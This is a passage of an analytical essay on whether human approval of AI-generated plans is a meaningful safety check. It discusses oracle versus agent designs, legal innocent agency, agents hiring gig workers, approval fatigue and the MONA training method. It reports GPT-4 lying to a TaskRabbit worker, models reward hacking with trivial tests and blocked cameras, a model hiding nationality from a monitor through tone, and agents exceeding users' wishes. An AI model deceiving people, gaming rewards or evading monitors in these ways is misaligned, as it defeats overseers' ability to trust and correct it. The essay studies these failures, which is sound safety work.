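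He also thinks that an agreement to stop at oracles would be easier to keep. A rule that the most advanced systems may only "output pixels onto a screen" is simple, and outside auditors have at least a chance of checking it, but if the rule were that agents must have a low impact on the world, people would argue endlessly about how low. Stopping at oracles might also leave a technical barrier in place, whereas a rogue employee could easily remove an existing agent's instruction to ask permission.

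Byrnes assumed that someone had already worked out how to make an oracle safe and honest. He expressed low confidence in the piece, and in 2022 he added a note saying it no longer reflected his thinking. One commenter replied that a company with a profitable system would insist the system was still a narrow tool that the rule didn't cover.

By 2026 the market had largely developed as Gwern predicted. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, titled the January issue of his newsletter "My agents are working. Are yours?" *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page by critics of the AI companies, gives the commercial explanation that users want agents and building them "makes business sense". Claude Code's use of auto mode as a default shows that human approval is under the same pressure.

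There is less evidence on learning. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to choose the next experiments. Gwern expected this process to work better than learning from a fixed set of data, but ARIA sees only "the early shoots" of it.

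Drexler's prediction has also proved partly right. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would arrive as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. But those services now include many agents, and Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* notes that he says little about when people would want agents anyway.

Widespread use of agents weakens Byrnes's case in practice. Ordinary software can turn a model's text into commands, so the technical barrier he hoped for is low. His rule would also now mean taking away systems' ability to act as they became more capable, after customers had come to depend on it. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because he was arguing about what people should agree to and never predicted that they would.

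## Plans that people carry out

When the bank's managers close eleven branches because a memo recommends it, the gate has no action to check, so any protection has to come from the managers. In September 2021, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how much protection people provide in such cases, in a long online conversation moderated by Nate Soares. Ngo asked Yudkowsky to consider a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at.

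Yudkowsky replied with an example in which a superintelligence designs microscopic machines. The design consists of DNA sequences that a laboratory can use to make proteins. The system could send the sequences directly to the laboratory, or people could read them and retype them into an email. Yudkowsky saw "no obvious difference to its safety" between the two options and asked Ngo where a difference would come from.

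Ngo answered that part of a plan helps whoever carries it out and part may harm them. He didn't think anyone could separate the two, but he hoped that training could make the harmful part small, especially if the system could give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to design such machines would be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He added that a short description can be safe without being useful, since he could easily write a program that just tells Ngo to save the world. He thought that finding a plan worth having takes difficult work, and that the danger lies in that work.

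Soares said that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous, meaning that a single instruction could pass its output straight to a machine. He is right about a person who just retypes the DNA sequence, since that person does exactly what the line of code would do, but most people who carry out plans do more than copy them.

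### What a person can add

A bank's branch manager may know that the road to the next branch floods every winter, though none of the bank's files mention it. People can use local knowledge like this to stop a bad plan, but only if the plan leaves them something to decide, so nobody can apply it to a string of DNA letters.

Someone who understands a plan may see that it will do harm and refuse to carry it out. But people won't understand a plan if it is too technical or they see too little of it. They can also understand a plan and still go along with it because they need the money or expect a colleague to do it if they don't.

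People also work slowly, which gives others time to object. The delay is shorter when a plan consists of short jobs and many people are available to do them. Finally, people have a reason to ask questions before they act, because courts can punish them. That reason is weak if they suspect nothing or if nobody could trace the harm back to them.

How much of this a plan meets with depends on who carries it out.

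| Executor | Example at the bank | What the person adds | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client who understands the plan | The finance director closes the branches | Understanding, local knowledge, delay, liability | A wish to refuse, since the client wants the result |
| A helper who does not know the purpose | A clerk posts sealed letters to borrowers | A little delay | Understanding, any grounds for refusal, and usually liability |
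| A hired contractor | A locksmith changes the locks of a closed branch | Skill, and some liability for the job itself | Knowledge of the client's aim, and a reason to ask about it |
| Many people who each see one piece | One employee lists customers, another drafts a letter, a third sends it | Knowledge of each piece | Anyone who understands the whole |

An honest client is probably the safest of the four, as long as they can tell a good plan from a bad one. But a thief who understands a plan for emptying the bank's accounts is more dangerous, because they will carry it out better.

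### Innocent agency

Criminal law has long dealt with people who unknowingly help commit a crime. *Innocent agency*, part of the Attorney-General's Department's guide to Australia's criminal code, cites an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her own small son found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The court held the mother guilty of murder, although she had not given the baby the laudanum herself.

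Lawyers call this doctrine innocent agency. *Accomplice Liability*, a section of an American textbook, says that a person with the required guilty mind is the main offender if they either commit the crime physically or use an "innocent human agent" to commit it. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, stresses that the instigator is the perpetrator, not an accessory, because the helper has committed no crime to be an accessory to. The doctrine has limits. The Australian guide requires proof that the defendant procured the other person's conduct as their agent, and Williams confines the doctrine to acts that a court can properly regard as the instigator's own. The theory behind the doctrine is less settled than its use. Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, objected that Williams had an unorthodox view of how acts relate to states of mind.

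The law treats a knowing helper differently. Capps's University of Chicago dissertation describes a principle that the legal scholar Sanford Kadish set out in 1985. Under this principle, someone whose conduct leads to a crime only through another person's voluntary action has not committed that crime, but may be guilty as an accomplice.

Applied to plans, these two rules support Yudkowsky in one case and Karnofsky in another. When a clerk retypes a DNA sequence without knowing what it does, responsibility stays with whoever set the task, much as Yudkowsky's example suggests. A finance director who understands the plan to close the branches and chooses it is the one who acts, as Karnofsky assumed a tool's user would be. The locksmith is in the clerk's position if the job looks ordinary, and in the director's if he knows that his customer is a burglar.

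However, the doctrine requires a guilty mind. If a criminal uses an AI system to plan a fraud and hire unknowing helpers, the criminal is the perpetrator and the law works normally. If the user asked for something innocent and the system came up with the harmful part by itself, responsibility passes back from the helper, but no person has the required intent. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *AI crime* describes this gap and proposes treating AI agents as a new category of actor, because criminal law recognises only persons and things. *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether punishing an AI system would achieve anything, since another copy could commit the same crime. A court might still find the user or developer careless, but that usually means proving a different and lesser wrong. Meanwhile,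 fear of punishment doesn't restrain the helper, who suspects nothing, or the AI system that made the plan.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known case of a person acting for a model dates from the release of GPT-4 in 2023. ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the log of the test in *The TaskRabbit example*. GPT-4 tried to get past CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The researchers supplied much of the plan. They gave the model a false name, a debit card with $250 on it and an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. They told it to hire somebody to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it.

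The worker opened the account, but the login page presented another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed handing the puzzle to a copy of itself, and a researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it. The worker did, but the website presented a second puzzle. Before GPT-4 sent that one, the worker asked, laughing, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 denied it, claimed to have a vision impairment and sent the puzzle, which the worker also solved. By the time GPT-4 had left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip and returned to the login page, the puzzle had expired, and the researchers ended the test.

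The worker's part in the story is at least as interesting as the lie, which press accounts emphasized. The worker noticed something odd and asked the right question, but accepted a false answer that was easy to believe and awkward to challenge. The attempt failed only because it was delayed and CAPTCHAs expire quickly.

### Scientists who follow a model's protocol

In the laboratory, the people carrying out the plan knew what it was for. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to improve a standard method of joining two pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to copy the result. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction. Scientists carried them out, counted the bacterial colonies and gave the best results back to the model. In one separate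 round, GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria.

Together, the best versions of the two steps produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. One included a pair of proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in such a method. The other involved spinning the bacteria down and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA. Scientists generally avoid this because they consider these cells fragile, but the scientists running the experiment followed the instruction, and it accounted for most of the gain.

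Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reported the same division of labour. OpenAI kept human ideas out so that it could measure the model's ability alone, and the scientists mainly carried out the experiments. They put off reactions whose ingredients were not in stock. They also retested the eight best reactions and found that many worked less well than they had at first. Safety came from decisions made before GPT-5 proposed anything, mainly the choice of a harmless system to work on.

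The collaborators also had a robot run one of the improved protocols. The robot's results improved on the standard method by a factor of 2.13, compared with 2.39 for human scientists, although it produced roughly a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes later work in which GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. This laboratory had a gate, because software checked whether the machines could physically perform each experiment before it ran. A harmful experiment that the machines could perform would have passed.

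The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that people in that laboratory, too, still had to improve protocols and handle chemicals. It also says a unit conversion error left one plate with only glucose and ribose, so it made no protein. A technician filling that plate by hand might well have noticed that most of the ingredients were missing.

### Agents that hire people

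In the TaskRabbit test, a researcher had to operate the website. Since February 2026, agents have been able to hire people directly through RentAHuman. An agent posts a job through a software interface, and the site holds the payment until the worker finishes. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the software engineer Alexander Liteplo founded the site with Patricia Tani. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles of workers.

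Some of the jobs are trivial. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes an experimental laundromat managed by AI.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site on 20 February. Customers had posted 99 of them (32.7 percent) through software rather than the website. Some of the posting looks automatic, since one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. But people can use the same software, so its use doesn't prove an AI agent was in charge.

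Most of the jobs were harmless, but the two researchers also found requests to open email accounts in bulk, pose as someone else in job interviews and get around login checks. The median pay across all jobs was $25 per worker. Seven jobs required workers to phone a public library and send the answers to an address where a program would read them. In another, an agent calling itself "Clawdia" asked for someone to hand a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time.

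These workers resemble the clerk with the sealed letters. They see the job description but not the aim behind it, and they can't tell whether the employer is human. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through software. Mehta and Deshkumar also describe a hypothetical fraud divided between two workers, one who opens verified accounts and another who poses as their owner. Neither would need to know that the other exists.

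The scale of this is easy to exaggerate. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job ads, but that figure probably counts places for workers, since a single job can offer hundreds. The 303 jobs in the study offered 12,049 places, exactly the number of jobs advertised on the site's homepage at the time. Workers had filled very few of those places. The Ars Technica reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing.

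### How often people follow advice

Far more people act on a chatbot's advice than work for an agent. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most of them discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

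Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had followed the advice, and the rate also stayed above 60 percent when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. If the person is supposed to check the plan, both findings are worrying, because a good check would be strictest when the stakes are high or the plan is strange.

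Nobody verified what participants did, and 59.5 percent reported following advice even after a chat about hobbies, so people may readily say they followed advice whether or not they did. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better measure of what the personal discussion added. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them, and the unfiltered rate was already low, at 0.09 percent of the model's messages. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how often people would follow bad advice. Much of the advice was presumably sensible, so following it doesn't show poor judgement.

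People may become slightly more likely to follow a chatbot's advice with repeated use. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people who talked to a chatbot over several sessions, and found that they took its advice slightly more often from session to session, whether or not it was personalised. At first, people took advice less often from the personalised versions. Luettgau and colleagues, who studied single conversations, found the reverse. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the rate at which people followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, so the effect of personalisation remains unclear.

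Luettgau and colleagues mention prominent cases in which chatbot conversations allegedly contributed to severe distress, psychotic episodes or suicide. Their trial can't settle those allegations, because its participants came from the general population and each had one short conversation, mostly about low-stakes matters.

### What a gate could cover

To hire somebody, an agent has to post a job, send messages and pay, and a gate can hold each of these actions. A spending limit would achieve little, because $25 is below almost any limit a business would find practical. The policy would have to treat hiring as a risk in itself, for example by requiring the user's approval for every job. It could also require every message to a stranger to say that it comes from an AI system and to name the person responsible. Under that rule, the TaskRabbit worker would have known without asking that the messages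 came from an AI system.

A gate can also check the wording of a job. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any job that moves payment or conversation off the site, and found that together they caught 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after classifying the same jobs, so the result probably overstates how well the rules work. They also acknowledge that a careful poster could evade the rules by rephrasing a request or splitting up a large job.

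Plans split into separate jobs are the harder problem. A gate that records everything an agent has commissioned could compare the jobs, much as it would add up transfers. But no calculation would show that several innocent errands amount to a fraud, and the record would lack any job that the agent's user or another agent had handed out separately. Customers posted 204 of the 303 jobs through the ordinary website. If some of them were following a chatbot's plan, a gate on the chatbot's actions would not have detected it.

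The same is true of the memo to the finance director. When the system answers the person who asked, it doesn't pay anyone, hire anyone or write to a stranger. A gate could withhold the memo, but it would then be checking answers as well as actions. The gate in Bengio's design would do this if it forecast enough harm. If the memo goes through, the only remaining check is the director's own judgment.

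## Whether a person can judge the plan

The finance director's approval protects the bank only as far as the director can tell a good plan from a bad one. The director asked for the memo because nobody at the bank could work out a plan unaided, but may still be able to judge one, because judging can be much easier than planning. Most people can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, including many who could never have solved it. A plan to rescue a bank may or may not be easier to judge than to make.

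### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky sketched his tool as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts and scores the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score.

In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky asked how each line of this loop would work. No program can try all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't try every route, and faster route-finding methods return a route within a known margin of the best one. Harder problems have no such margin, so the resulting plan depends on which plans the search can easily generate as well as on what the user wanted. His example was the Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20. People did this by inventing new methods, and a planner that outdid them would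 need to do original research and write its own code.

Yudkowsky listed four parts of the sketch that Karnofsky had named but not explained. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would do, find good plans without trying them all, and explain the chosen plan. He called these parts "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work.

A person asked to approve a plan may be unable to judge the reasons for it. If Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, told a player to move a pawn, the full answer to "Why?" would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. No person could read it, and a summary short enough to read would leave out nearly all of the reason. Or suppose a planner proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Yudkowsky pointed out that people couldn't confirm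 for themselves that the protein would even fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky thought other things would go wrong if designers responded by requiring plans to be understandable. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that he will die soon, unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The answer is easy to understand, and it scores well because the score covers only the disease and the cost. Yudkowsky argued that other scores have their own problems. A system scored on good outcomes might tell a lie that leads to one, and a system scored on the user's happiness might talk the user into taking drugs.

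The reply makes a good case that "just show the user the plan" isn't yet a design. It doesn't establish how much a person's approval is worth. Yudkowsky wrote that he had thought a lot about what is gained when a human approves a suggestion, but had made little progress on stating it precisely.

### The best-looking of 1,000 plans

A simple model makes part of this precise. Let V be the true value of a plan and E the judge's error, so that the judge sees the score

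S = V + E.

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The average plan is then worth 0, and the judge's errors are about as large as the real differences between plans.

The system offers 1,000 plans and the judge approves the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 is about 3.24 on average. S has variance 2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Since V and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score:

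expected V, given S = S/2.

The winning plan is therefore worth about 2.3. Half of its apparent value came from the judge's error, although nobody tried to deceive the judge, who was right on average across all the plans.

Approval still helped, because a plan picked at random would have been worth 0. But the best plan on the list was worth 3.24, and the judge probably didn't choose it. If the system offers a million plans, the chosen plan scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. More searching gives the bank a better plan, but it also widens the gap between the plan's score and its worth.

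The result is much worse if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example that also has a single hump in the middle. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically in the hundreds, while true values rarely exceed 4. The judge approves the plan they overrated most, and its true value averages about 0. Offering a million plans doesn't help. If instead the true values have heavy tails and the errors don't, a plan with an extremely high score is probably extremely good.

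The bank can't easily tell which case it is in. Heavy-tailed errors are plausible wherever some trick makes a plan look far better than it is, such as moving the losses to a subsidiary that the director doesn't examine. An average of 0 may also be too optimistic. Yudkowsky believes that most plans powerful enough to do something very difficult are harmful. If so, a judge who does no better than chance will usually approve a harmful one.

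### Plans built to win approval

In the model, errors are accidents, but a planner trained to win approval has a reason to look for them, like Drexler's adviser, which gained by playing down the redundancies. One commenter on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky pointed out that if developers instead reward plans that sound effective, however unpleasant, the system will produce effective plans that nobody wants to carry out.

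In a related discussion, somebody answered that people would see the system producing manipulative plans and correct it. That would work for clumsy manipulation, but correction can also teach a system to hide what it is doing, as it did when OpenAI penalised thoughts about cheating. Another suggestion was to define manipulation as any plan expected to change how favourably the reader views later plans. A program could try to measure this, but a good, honest plan also makes its reader more favourable to the next one, so the rule would penalise earning trust as well as abusing it.

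Checking a planner's record isn't a full answer either. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a theoretical study of advice from an AI system that may be hostile, concludes that a hostile system's predictions can match established data while its advice is still harmful. The study uses the example of a treatment for irregular heartbeat, which doctors currently recommend on the basis of a patient's age and a few other facts. An AI system could use many more facts to personalise the advice. Suppose the data show that the treatment helps 60 percent of patients of a certain age. A hostile system could predict success for 60 percent of them but pick the wrong ones. The total would match the data, which couldn't reveal the error because they don't include the extra facts.

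### A danger nobody asked about

In 2020, AI safety researcher John Wentworth described a plan that is honest and works as promised but still leads to disaster. A user asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. He builds it, it works, and he posts the design online. Soon everyone has clean power, and nobody can withdraw the design. He never thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing in his request called for mentioning it.

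Wentworth compared such a system to a table saw, which is safe only if its user is careful. A saw's dangers are obvious, but people want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, where they are least likely to see the dangers. He concluded that the system itself has to check whether its output is safe. Its designers then need to ask the right questions only once, whereas if safety depends on users, any of them could forget to ask.

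One commenter replied that nothing is inherently safe, and that people had only claimed that a tool wouldn't work against its user. He also expected accidents to keep getting rarer, as they have for centuries, because people learn from them and build better ways of checking. This is a fair answer for accidents that people survive and can study, but they might not survive the one in Wentworth's example.

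Another reader argued that the story is about misuse. He thought the trouble comes from giving everybody access to a dangerous technology, and that the remedy is to control who can use the model and for what. A third proposed that the system keep talking to the user until it was clear that the user understood and accepted the consequences. A fourth doubted that a model trained to imitate human writing would be even as careful as people are. If 99 in 100 inventors of such a generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, the only published design would come from the one who didn't notice, and the model would imitate that inventor.

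The bank could easily make the same kind of mistake. The memo would call in loans to small firms, and nobody asked whether those firms are one another's customers. If they are, calling in all the loans at once could ruin firms that were paying on time. The director can guard against some of this by always asking what else could go wrong. Asking takes almost no effort, and it works well when the planner is honest and understands the danger.

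### Approval as a habit

Even a person who can judge a plan may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93 percent and calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless.

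In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task in an artificial environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The AI classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The testers' refusal rate also fell with repetition, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

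The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The comparison is with people clicking through requests, not with careful reviewers, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. Even so, with a refusal rate of only 5 percent, a person's approval at that stage provides very little assurance.

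Users treat whole plans differently, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Many of them may want something else, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but they are evidently reading the plans. This suggests asking a person to judge one plan carefully rather than a hundred steps by reflex, provided that something else checks the steps.

Careful reading isn't enough if people trust the adviser for bad reasons. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's advice automation bias. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on it. Participants answered 30 tricky two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The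 researchers had told some AI advisers always to argue for the right answer and others always to argue for the wrong one.

When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, the reliable adviser persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the always-right one 38 percent, but Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Participants also tended to trust an AI adviser from the start and to lose trust only when they saw it fail. In the one experiment that compared AI and human advisers, the AI advisers persuaded people 83 percent of the time and the human advisers 65 percent.

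The researchers chose hard questions, and students in an earlier trial had answered only 47 percent of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. People would presumably resist bad advice better on subjects they know. But a director who needs a plan from an AI system also lacks the knowledge to judge it well. It may take the bank a year to learn whether closing the branches was a mistake, and it will never learn how the rejected plans would have turned out.

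### Chess players with lying advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study hostile advice on a small scale, since chess programs play far better than any person and every game ends with a clear result. A player receives advice from a program designed either to help the player win or to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each program but not which one is giving the advice, and the hostile program is likely enough that always following the advice is worse than always ignoring it.

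A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later, because the player would stop listening if it suggested obvious blunders. This takes an understanding of people as well as of chess. The strongest moves sometimes look bizarre, so a friendly adviser may have to suggest moves whose strength the player can recognise. It can't prove its good intentions by declaring them, because a hostile adviser can say the same things. Miller and colleagues suggested that the player might do better with one adviser of each kind, debating each other's recommendations.

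They also described when a player should follow advice without understanding it. If a prize is behind one of ten doors, a guess succeeds one time in ten, so a guide who is honest one time in five is worth following. Likewise, a chess player who has almost lost should follow an adviser's suggestions even if the adviser is probably hostile. Organisations desperate for a plan are in a similar position, so their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good.

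In November 2023, volunteers tried a version with people as advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which Alex, a fairly weak player, faced a computer and took advice from three stronger players, one honest and two lying. Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70 percent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice for most of the game, planning to betray Alex later, but the computer's position collapsed before he could. At one point he made up a warning that Alex's queen might get trapped, to steer him away from the move all three advisers thought was best. The danger turned out to be real, so the warning saved Alex from a serious mistake that the honest adviser had supported. Later the honest adviser recommended a winning pawn move, but nobody would follow the advice because the move looked like a trick.

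Alex said he had concentrated on judging the moves and hadn't tried to test the advisers. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones, and believed he played better than he would have alone. This is some evidence that judging is easier than planning, although his advisers weren't very far above his level.

In the second game the gap was wider. The player was new to chess, sometimes got the notation wrong, and was running out of time when one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook at once and was soon checkmated. Afterwards he said he was sure that the adviser who had suggested the capture was lying, and he identified the other liar too. The player in the first game had won despite misjudging his advisers. The organiser blamed the second result partly on the confusion over notation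 and the lack of time, but one commenter objected that confused people in a hurry are exactly what the experiment was supposed to represent.

The organiser ran only two games, which prove very little. Telling people to be suspicious may also do harm. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) warned teams of AI chess players that a member might be lying. With the warning, the typical final advantage of teams with no liar fell from about two pawns to half a pawn, though teams that did have a liar played better.

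### Experts judging research proposals

Unlike chess games, most plans have no referee. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied proposals for AI safety research, which are about as hard to judge as any plans. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored them again.

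At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent, counting only judgments the researchers reported making with strong confidence. Some of the early disagreement was about whether a technique would work, and some arose because one person had misread the proposal.

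In the selection model, two judges whose independent errors are as large as the real differences between plans agree on about two pairs in three, close to the 68 percent. Agreement of 53 percent implies errors with almost ten times the variance of the real differences. The best-looking of 1,000 plans would then be worth about 1.0 rather than 2.3. This calculation is rough because it assumes that each proposal has one true value and that all disagreement is error, but it suggests how little an expert's first impression may be worth.

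To test AI models as judges, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 percent of the time when it reasoned at length, but only 48 percent at its lowest effort. Nearly all the others did no better than chance. Some chose differently when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question at the top of the page, despite instructions not to.

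Both percentages measure agreement with a researcher, so neither shows how often anyone picks the research that would have worked better. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, three for each of five questions. That is less time than many directors would give a major decision, but probably more than most people give a chatbot's plan.

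### Separate critics

A bank that doubts its own judgment can ask for more opinions. In the selection model, averaging four judges with independent errors halves the typical error and raises the winning plan's value from 2.3 to about 2.9. If all four make the same mistakes, as copies of one AI model might, their average is no better than a single judgment.

Anthropic protects the classifier in auto mode from persuasion much as Fokou protected the second language model in Parallax. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's explanations. In Anthropic's test, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it.

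AI critics are much better at spotting dangerous commands than at choosing between research proposals. A command that deletes a production database is bad for reasons people can list in advance, but nobody has a similar list for judging research or a plan to rescue a bank. A critic that reads no explanations would also struggle to judge a memo, because a memo is mostly explanation.

Debate between critics is meant to help a judge who knows less than they do. One reader of the second chess game took it as evidence against the idea. He argued that when the gap in skill is too wide, the judge can follow only general principles, which both sides can appeal to. The right move depends on details of the position that the judge can't assess.

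### Training on foresight alone

Instead of improving the judge, developers can try to train a planner that has no reason to go beyond what the judge understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

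r(s, a) + expected later rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. The later rewards can teach it to use one step to set up the next in ways that the overseer doesn't notice. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", replaces them:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing how it turns out. The system can still learn to take actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

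In one test, a language model rewrote invented loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality, but it learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then based its decision on the tone. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The model trained with MONA didn't signal nationality through tone, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

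In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for each test the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests and then bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code. The third experiment used a simple grid where an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. Ordinary training taught the agent to block a camera with one box so that it could score twice, but MONA didn't.

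MONA removes the reward for multi-step deception but not for single-step deception. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of an action, and that MONA can't prevent flattery in a single answer. A memo is a single answer, so a planner trained this way could still learn to write memos that directors like more than they should.

The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly through a brilliant move that experts first took for a blunder. A program trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems because they consider the risks too small to justify the loss.

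MONA's protection is easy to undo by accident. When the researchers based approval on how the loan decision turned out, the hidden signals about nationality returned. But Jones and colleagues found that people learned whom to trust only when they saw the results of the advice. A bank using MONA would therefore have to let its judges learn from past results while keeping the result of each plan out of the reward for that plan.

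### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more reliably than plans. A person or machine can write a proof in a formal language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can then check each step. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem is true, even if the proof is thousands of pages long, nobody understands it, and it was written by a system nobody trusts. In the selection model, such a checker has zero error, so searching through a million attempted proofs can't turn up an invalid one that passes.

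People still have to read the theorem. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts any list of numbers in ascending order, with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. With that condition added, the theorem covers what people mean by sorting, and a proof of it is as good as a perfect judge.

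The method works because someone can state the whole claim. The bank could get a proof that a payment schedule never exceeds its daily ceiling, because that is arithmetic. But any proof that closing eleven branches will reduce losses would have to start from assumptions about how customers, staff and competitors will behave, and the director would have to judge those assumptions instead of the plan. In the discussion of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, one participant asked about a system that only proves theorems and has no data about the physical world. Another answered that it would be safe but about as useful as "an expensive rock".

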